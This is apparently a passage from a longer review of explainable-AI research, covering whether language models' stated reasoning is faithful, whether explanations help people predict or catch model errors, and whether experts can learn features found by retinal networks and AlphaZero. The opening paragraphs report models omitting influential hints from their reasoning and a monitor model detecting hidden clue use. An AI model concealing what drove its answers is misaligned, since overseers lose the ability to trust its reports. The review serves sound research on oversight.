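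They also had the models answer each question many times. When the hint was a professor's supposed opinion, one model mentioned it at least once in 16 attempts in almost 90 per cent of cases, while the other two did so in less than half. For hints in the form of metadata or black squares, extra attempts made little difference. This supports the distinction between incomplete and false reasoning, but it does not help the applicant much, because they receive only one explanation. If it omits the manager's note, they will be misled even if another would have included it.

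METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, defends incomplete reasoning on more practical grounds in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It gave models mathematics problems too hard for them, together with clues to the answers. Some clues were so complicated that the models could not use them without writing out steps. In 21,272 runs with such clues, METR found three where a model plausibly hid both the steps and its use of a clue. A second model, which read the reasoning but never saw the clues, detected their use 99.3 per cent of the time and wrongly flagged 3.8 per cent of honest solutions. Detection was almost as good for clues that needed no written steps.

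This is strong evidence that an overseer can learn a lot from reasoning that omits something, at least in mathematics, where a model that works out the answer leaves a derivation and one that copies it usually does not. Loan decisions lack this contrast because a model can take account of the hour on the form without working anything out. A paragraph about income and debts would look much the same whether or not the hour determined the decision. METR's most reassuring result will also apply to fewer tasks as newer models get better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning.

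The bank can still test a stated reason by changing the application and running the model again. Without that check, asking the model what would change its answer may not help. Pafla and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary clinic that sends patients with chest pain to a cardiologist the same day if they score at least 2 points. An abnormal heart trace adds 1 point, a raised blood marker adds 1, and being over 65 adds half a point. Staff can see that a patient with 1.5 points will qualify if the blood marker turns out to be raised. The clinic then switches to a chatbot. When a doctor asks what would reverse its recommendation, the chatbot replies that the answer depends on the overall picture. The reply may be accurate, but the doctor cannot check it or use it to predict the next case.

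### Predicting what a model will do

Explanations can help people predict a model's outputs, help them notice its errors, or make them feel that they understand it. Researchers need to measure these outcomes separately, because an explanation can improve one without improving the others.

Tests of how well people can predict a model's outputs measure its *simulatability*. In the version that *ConSim* (2025) describes, participants learn the task, study examples of the model's predictions with or without explanations, and then guess what the model would predict for new inputs. The benefit of an explanation is the difference in accuracy between people who had it and people who did not.

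Three earlier experiments set the pattern for this research. In a study published in 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had 3,800 people use linear models that estimated New York apartment prices. The models had either two or eight inputs, and only some participants could see the weights. People predicted the model's estimates best when it had two inputs and they could see the weights.

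Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal tested five explanation methods on text and tables in 2020. They found clear benefits in only two cases. LIME helped people predict a model's output on tables, and a method based on similar examples helped them predict how the output would change when the input changed. Julien Colin and colleagues tested heat maps on more than a thousand people in 2022. The maps helped people discover that a classifier was telling huskies from wolves by the background, but did not help with a set of more varied photographs.

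Recent studies have examined language models' own explanations. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 people a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, and asked them to predict its answer to a related question, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it. Participants' accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent; guessing would give about 50. The study used 100 questions of each of seven types, so a gain this small could easily be due to chance.

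The participants' comments show why the gain was so small. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also applied to the new question, but not when the question changed a condition they hadn't mentioned. Sometimes a persuasive detail led people to abandon a correct prediction. The €3,000 counterfactual has the same weakness, because it lets the applicant predict the result of only one change.

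Because experiments on people are slow and expensive, many researchers now use language models as stand-in readers, and these studies report larger gains. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested explanations from 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases. One task was to judge from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Five other models saw the first model's answer in one case and predicted its answer in another that, in most tasks, differed in at most two facts. They did so with and without its explanation. The researchers then calculated

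(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

which is the share of wrong predictions that the explanation corrects, after subtracting any it causes. If accuracy rises from 80 to 86 per cent, the result is 6/20, or 30 per cent. Across the 18 models, accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and the share of errors removed was between 11 and 36.5 per cent.

Some explanations made readers' predictions worse. In 5 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the model, all five readers made the wrong prediction after reading the explanation. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should carry on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to carry on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

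Explanations may also help for reasons that have little to do with the model they describe. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a different model that had given the same answer, and the replacements were nearly as useful. The Claude 4.5 models' own explanations, for example, removed 30.2 per cent of errors, while the replacements removed 28.0 per cent. The difference was consistent across all model families, which suggests that models have some knowledge of their own decisions that outsiders lack, but most of the benefit came from reasons that another capable model could have written.

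A second experiment supports the same conclusion. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared several kinds of explanation for answers to questions about short passages, with GPT-5-mini as the main reader. The table shows the change in how often GPT-5-mini predicted a model's next answer exactly, with the range across three small models.

| Explanation of the previous answer | Change in percentage points |
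|---|---|
| The most influential word or phrase | −1.1 to +0.6 |
| The most influential sentence | +9.9 to +16.9 |
| A justification written after the answer | +2.8 to +4.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer | +18.4 to +24.0 |

Attributions to single words were almost useless, while attributions to whole sentences helped a good deal. Step-by-step reasoning seems to help most, but much of its effect came from the information it gave about the passage. One model's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and predictions of other models' answers by an average of 18.2 points.

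It is also doubtful that stand-in readers behave like people. In the study with 28 people, explanations improved the language models' predictions by about 15 to 31 points on average, compared with 2 points for the people. On the questions both answered, the language model agreed with people's predictions only about 60 per cent of the time. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that such readers can bypass the explanations. The results from stand-in readers show that explanations contain useful information, but they are weak evidence that an applicant would extract it.

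### Noticing when a model is wrong

People who can predict a model's output can still be bad at catching its mistakes. In the apartment experiments, participants who could see the model's weights were worse at noticing its large errors, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

The best recent evidence on decisions comes from a meta-analysis of 27 articles, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026). ("XAI" stands for explainable AI.) Haag compared how many yes-or-no decisions people got right in these experiments. People who received an AI prediction with an explanation did better than people who had no help by 0.52 standard deviations, but better than people who received only the prediction by just 0.09. With a difference of 0.09, a randomly chosen person who received the explanation would do better than a randomly chosen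 person who received only the prediction about 52 or 53 times in 100.

The true benefit may be smaller still. The gain over AI advice alone was 0.05 in studies with a low risk of bias, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and 0.28 in studies with a high risk. Haag also found no clear difference between types of explanation. The gain was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar cases and −0.02 for counterfactuals. Only the figure for attributions was clearly above zero, but the other two estimates are too imprecise to conclude that attributions are better.

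These experiments measured the quality of people's decisions, which shows only indirectly whether they noticed errors. Someone advised by an AI can do better than the AI only by overruling it when it is wrong, so a gain close to zero suggests that explanations rarely help people do this. Alternatively, explanations might help people catch some errors but also lead them to reject some good advice. Pafla and colleagues cite several studies in which explanations such as heat maps made people rely more on an AI when its output was incorrect. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) mentions an experiment in which meaningless explanations made it harder for the 60 participants to judge how well a system performed.

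A loan officer who reads "income +0.25, debts +0.18" can't tell from these scores whether the prediction is right, because they describe how the network reached its prediction equally well either way. To catch an error, the officer needs a fact the network wasn't given, such as that the applicant starts a better job next month, and needs to see that it matters. A counterfactual about income could help the officer see this, but only if the officer has the missing fact.

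### Feeling that one understands

Explanations seem to raise people's confidence more easily than their accuracy. In Hong and Roth's experiment with 28 people, average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale after they read the explanations, while accuracy barely changed. No group repeated the task without an explanation, so some of the increase in confidence may have come from seeing the same question twice.

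A larger experiment included the control group that this one lacked. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked 189 people to choose the best age for imaginary Americans to start claiming their state pensions. After each of ten practice problems, everyone saw the correct answer. A third of the participants also received a useful explanation, for example that a person with a long lifespan should claim later to get larger monthly payments. Another third received an empty one, for example that claiming at 70 would produce the most benefits for this person. The rest received no explanation. Everyone then solved ten new problems without help.

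| Explanation during practice | Average error on the new problems |
|---|---|
| Useful | 2.52 years |
| Empty | 3.05 years |
| None | 2.87 years |

People who read empty explanations did no better than people who read none, but they were as satisfied with the AI system as people who read useful ones. The bank could easily write an empty explanation: "Our system considered your income, debts and other circumstances, and your overall risk was above our limit." This is true, but the applicant could have guessed all of it from the refusal.

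The experiment is less conclusive about how much useful explanations help. They clearly reduced errors compared with empty explanations, but the difference from no explanation fell just short of statistical significance, although it was significant on a second measure, the bonuses people earned for accuracy. The researchers also wrote the explanations themselves, for a problem whose best solution they could calculate. An explanation extracted from a large network would probably be harder to learn from.

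People can correct a false feeling of understanding by testing it. Shymanski and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which participants overestimated how well they understood a system after reading explanations of single predictions. They rated their understanding lower after trying to answer questions about the system. The bank could ask applicants on its website to guess whether a changed application would succeed, then show them the network's answer. Applicants who expected paying off their debts to leave the risk at 0.55 would then find out that they had misread the scores.

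The most useful reply to this applicant would be a short list of counterfactuals covering both income and debts, with a note that everything else must stay the same. This recommendation is based on what a counterfactual contains rather than on experiments. The studies in the meta-analysis measured how well people classify cases, and did not test whether refused applicants learned how to succeed.

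| Explanation | What it conveys | Best evidence about its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Score for each input (SHAP, LIME) | How much of the prediction the method assigns to each fact | Haag: decisions 0.11 standard deviations better than with AI advice alone |
| Heat map | Where in an image the output is sensitive | Colin and colleagues: helped people discover a reliance on the background, but not in a more varied set of photographs |
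| Counterfactual | A change that would have reversed the decision | Haag: no measurable improvement in decisions (−0.02), with wide uncertainty |
| Similar past cases | Which earlier cases the model represents in a similar way | Haag: a gain of 0.07, indistinguishable from zero |
| A language model's own account | Considerations that support the decision, which may not have caused it | Hong and Roth: people's predictions 2 points more accurate, with a large rise in confidence; Young: models acknowledged influential hints 39.7 to 89.9 per cent of the time |

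## Whether people can be taught what a model has found

A list of changes that would have led to approval helps an applicant with one decision, but someone who had learned what the network found in the bank's data could judge new applicants without the network. Researchers have tried this kind of teaching in two areas where a model could do something that experts could not. One group taught eye doctors to tell men's eyes from women's, and another taught chess grandmasters to find moves that a program prefers. If people can learn such a skill, the obstacle was practical, but if they fail even with good teaching, it may be a limit of human perception or memory.

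### Male and female eyes

Doctors photograph the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, to look for disease. Specialists could not tell from these photographs whether a patient was a man or a woman, just as they could not see race in x-rays, and until 2018 doctors did not know it was possible. That year Poplin and colleagues reported a network that did it with an AUC of 0.97, which means that when given one man's photograph and one woman's, it ranked them correctly about 97% of the time.

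Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, objected that nobody had replicated the result, that Poplin and colleagues had not shared their model, and that the heat maps Poplin and colleagues published highlighted nothing more specific than two regions of the eye. Eye doctors had begun to speculate about what the network was using, and one whimsical suggestion was traces of mascara. Dieck and colleagues then trained their own network, which classified 82.9 per cent of photographs correctly. That accuracy usually corresponds to an AUC of about 0.91, so they confirmed that the signal exists but did not match the original score.

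Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, came closer, with an AUC of 0.93 and an accuracy of 86.5 per cent. Their network's accuracy fell to 78.6 per cent on photographs from a London eye hospital. Within that set, it was 85.4 per cent for eyes with a healthy fovea, the spot responsible for sharp central vision, and 69.4 per cent for eyes with a diseased one. The network had therefore learned something that applies beyond its training data, but disease can make its predictions less accurate.

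Scores are much lower when researchers have fewer photographs. Poplin and colleagues trained on about 1.8 million and Korot and colleagues on about 174,000. Berk, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from small data*, had only about 2,500 and reached an AUC of 0.72 at best. The datasets vary in other ways too, but this pattern suggests that the sexes differ in many faint ways, because a network could probably learn a single obvious difference from a few thousand examples.

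### From a heat map to a hypothesis

Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), set out to discover some of these differences and teach them to doctors. They worked in five steps:

1. They trained a network on 3,306 photographs of healthy eyes. Its AUC was 0.73 on one set of new photographs and 0.66 on another.
2. They made heat maps, which highlighted the optic disc (where the nerve leaves the eye), the blood vessels and sometimes the fovea. They also altered photographs to make the network rate them as more male or more female. The "male" versions gained thick, tube-like structures and a sharper optic disc.
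3. From these pictures they wrote down 14 hypotheses that they could measure, such as that men's vessels have more branches.
4. They measured all 14 features in 100 new photographs. Nine differed significantly between the sexes.
5. They measured those nine in another 400 photographs, and five differed again.

On average, the men's vessels had more branches, more junctions and a greater total length. They also covered more of one quarter of the retina, and the area around the optic disc was darker.

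The last step was necessary because small samples can exaggerate differences. Men averaged 50 more branches than women in the 100 photographs, but only 16 more in the 400 (351 versus 335). Individuals typically differed from the average for their sex by about 60 branches.

The failed hypotheses show how little a heat map conveys. The maps highlighted the optic disc, so Delavari and colleagues tested its size, its brightness and the sharpness of its edge. None of these differences held up, but one in the ring of tissue just outside the disc did. Dieck and colleagues also started from the regions that most affected their network's predictions, which they looked for by covering parts of photographs with grey squares. The results pointed to the optic disc and the centre of the retina, so the team marked both by hand in 15,000 photographs, but the sizes and positions hardly distinguished men from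 women. They noticed that the vessels branch out from the disc at different angles in men and women only after looking through hundreds of photographs.

Delavari's group ran into the same problem in a later study, *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025), in which all the patients had retinal damage from diabetes. The heat maps for women centred on the macula, the central part of the retina, and those for men on the optic disc and the vessels further out. Delavari and colleagues suggest that diabetes may damage men's and women's eyes differently, with women at greater risk of swelling in the macula. But they acknowledge that the maps do not show which features the network used there. It could have used signs of disease, or a difference in colour that is also present in healthy eyes. Their suggestion has not yet been tested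 by measurement, and nine of the 14 hypotheses failed that test.

### Fifteen minutes of training

In the 2023 study, the researchers then taught the differences to 26 eye doctors and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs. Participants first saw 100 pairs of photographs and picked the man's from each pair, which had one of a man and one of a woman. They then trained for about 15 minutes, with a short presentation on the differences and 50 practice pairs with the correct answers, and took the test again.

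| Group | Correct before training | Correct after training |
|---|---|---|
| Eye doctors | 51.6 per cent | 65.9 per cent |
| Non-experts | 52.0 per cent | 66.2 per cent |

Before training, neither group did significantly better than guessing. Years of looking at retinas gave the doctors no advantage, either at the start or in learning the task. Delavari and colleagues compare this with an older experiment on telling the sex of day-old chicks, a job that was thought to take years to master. Beginners did about as well as professionals once someone had pointed out a simple feature to look for. In both cases, people could see well enough but did not know where to look. The retina task required no new concept, since any eye doctor knows what a branching vessel is.

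An earlier attempt was much less successful. Dieck and colleagues made an online quiz that taught people to judge the angle between certain veins, gave them 50 practice photographs and tested them on 50 more. The 210 people who completed it averaged 54 per cent correct, only slightly better than guessing, though the best reached about 70 per cent. Part of the difference arises because the quiz showed one photograph at a time, which is harder than choosing between two. A score of 66 per cent on pairs corresponds to about 61 or 62 per cent on single photographs. The rest may be because the vein angle is a weak clue or is hard to judge by eye.

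### The model's reason or a useful clue

Delavari and colleagues note that people did about as well after training as the network did, which they say fits the idea that people adopted all the knowledge taken from it. But people and the network could reach similar scores by using different clues. Dieck and colleagues found no significant correlation between people's confidence in classifying photographs and that of the network they studied, which is a reason to doubt that the two used the same clues.

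The measurements confirm that men's and women's eyes differ in five ways, but not that the network uses those differences. An earlier version of the study, *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2023), started from a network of a different design and arrived at the same five. This could mean that both networks rely on them, or that the same researchers had similar ideas when they looked at both sets of pictures. They could test this by lightening the ring around the optic disc in photographs of men and checking whether the network then rates them as less likely to be male. Until someone does so, we can say that people learned clues a network helped to uncover, but not that they learned how the network tells the sexes apart.

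People may also have learned something that nobody told them. Someone who always chose the eye with more vessel junctions, the most informative of the five features, would be right in about 58 per cent of pairs drawn from the 400 photographs, assuming bell-shaped distributions. Combining all five features perfectly would raise this to about 65 per cent if they varied independently. The true figure is probably lower, because junctions, branches and total length measure nearly the same thing. Yet people reached 66 per cent by eye. The test photographs may have shown clearer differences than the 400 did, or participants may have picked up other clues from the 50 practice pairs, perhaps without being able to describe them. All participants received both the presentation and the practice, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Adding a group that only practised would show how much the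 explanation contributed.

### Concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became stronger than any person. It combines a neural network, which evaluates positions, with a search through possible sequences of moves. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract ideas from AlphaZero that people did not have and teach them to four of the world's best players.

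They started from positions where AlphaZero's search clearly preferred one sequence of moves to another. For each position along both sequences, they recorded the network's activations. They then looked for a list of weights, most of them zero, that would make the score

weight 1 × activation 1 + weight 2 × activation 2 + …

higher in the preferred sequence than in the other one at every step. In an invented example with three activations, the preferred sequence has the values 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4, and the other has 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4. Weights of 0, 1 and 0 give scores of 0.9 and 0.1, so they pick out something present in the preferred plan and nearly absent from the alternative. Schut and colleagues call such a list of weights a concept. To show what it means, they search for other positions where the same weights distinguish the better plan from the worse one.

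This procedure produces many candidate concepts, so the researchers kept only those that were teachable and new. To test whether a concept was teachable, they trained another network on examples of it and measured whether that network got better at playing similar positions. This removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. To test whether a concept was new, they checked whether it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones, which removed 27.1 per cent of the rest. About 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both tests.

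*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the study, describes a position where White is attacking the black king. Most players would continue the attack by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to the back row and slowly regroups on the other side of the board, which is the only way to keep an advantage. The researchers describe the idea roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, but say that any such label oversimplifies it. They therefore taught the machine's concepts by example, so they didn't need to coin new words for them.

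### Four grandmasters

Each grandmaster first tried to solve a set of puzzles based on the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's moves, and then tried another set. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice. The percentages fit tests of 12 puzzles for three of the players and 16 for the fourth, which gives these results:

| Player | Before | After | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
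| 1 | 0 per cent | 42 per cent | 0, then 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 33 per cent | 58 per cent | 4, then 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 25 per cent | 42 per cent | 3, then 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 38 per cent | 44 per cent | 6, then 7 of 16 |

All four players improved, but the fourth solved only one more puzzle than before. The second player's gain of three could also be luck. Someone with a constant 45 per cent chance of solving each puzzle would solve at least three more on a second test of 12 about 15 per cent of the time. Together, the players went from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52. A difference that large would arise by chance only a few per cent of the time if the puzzles were independent and both sets were equally hard. Neither condition is certain, and the puzzles may not be independent because several illustrated the same concept.

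Even if the improvement is real, the concepts may not have caused it. Schut and colleagues describe no control group. A player who has just seen a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions may realise that the obvious attacking move is usually wrong in these puzzles and start looking for quiet alternatives. That would raise the player's score without their grasping a particular concept. A control group could study AlphaZero's moves in puzzles about different concepts and then take the same final test. If that group improved just as much, the players had learned something about the puzzles or AlphaZero's general style.

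The players' comments suggested that they understood and appreciated AlphaZero's plans. The comments are some evidence of understanding, because these players judge chess plans exceptionally well, but people can also feel that they understand after reading empty explanations. In the published version, the researchers write more cautiously that their results "suggest an improvement".

The study also cannot show what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the filter selected concepts that were likely to be teachable. The filter rejected 97.6 per cent of the candidates, but that does not show that people could not learn them. Many may have been accidental patterns in the activations rather than real ideas, and others may have been too hard for the student network but not for a grandmaster.

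*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, by Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, gives some reason to expect difficulty with the rest. They studied a different chess network and trained simple detectors to find six familiar concepts in its activations, such as control of the centre. The detectors were up to 85 per cent accurate in the early layers but typically only 50 to 65 per cent accurate in a late one. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the deeper layers work in an "alien" way. A less dramatic reading is that the network has already used these concepts by then and no longer has to keep them separate. They did not try to teach anyone what the late layers contain, so their result does not show whether people could learn it.

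### How much of the advantage people gained

To estimate how much of a model's advantage people acquired, we divide their improvement by the gap between their original score and the model's. In the table, we assume that people started at 50 per cent on the quiz, because they weren't tested before the training. AlphaZero scores 100 per cent in the chess study because its moves are used as the correct answers.

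| People and model | Before | After | Model | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz-takers and the network of Dieck and colleagues | 50 | 54 | 82.9 | 12 per cent |
| Eye doctors and the network of Delavari and colleagues | 51.6 | 65.9 | 66 to 73 | 67 to 100 per cent |
| Eye doctors and the network of Poplin and colleagues | 51.6 | 65.9 | 97 | 31 per cent |
| Grandmasters and AlphaZero | 25 | 46 | 100 | 28 per cent |

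These figures are rough, since the doctors and Poplin's network did not judge the same photographs, and the chess puzzles are only a small, selected part of the game. People were also tested immediately after training, not months later. Still, the doctors' results suggest that people can learn most of what a weak network has learned, while a strong network still performs far better than they do.

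The doctors could hardly have matched the strongest network, because their teachers had studied a much weaker one. Better teaching material might close part of the gap. But if the strong network relies on many faint differences, people would have trouble using them even with a complete list. Suppose each difference alone identifies the man's eye in 57 per cent of male-female pairs. Reaching an AUC of 0.97 would then take about 110 such differences, if they were independent, which is more than anyone could weigh in their head while looking at a photograph.

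In *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters*, Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2023) measured 54 features of the retina, such as colours and vessel angles, in 109 schoolchildren. When the children were eleven and a half, only five features differed significantly between boys and girls, and even on those the two groups overlapped. But a simple formula that combined all 54 predicted sex with an AUC of 0.73. The same approach had reached 0.78 in young adults, better than the trained doctors managed by eye, even though people had chosen every feature it used. The limit on combining clues therefore applies to unaided judgement, and a doctor with measuring software and a formula can get past it and still read what went into the result.

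Chess players cannot use such help during a game. Part of AlphaZero's advantage also comes from calculation rather than concepts. A grandmaster who has learned to consider regrouping on the other side of the board still has to work out whether the opponent can exploit the delay, and AlphaZero can check far more replies.
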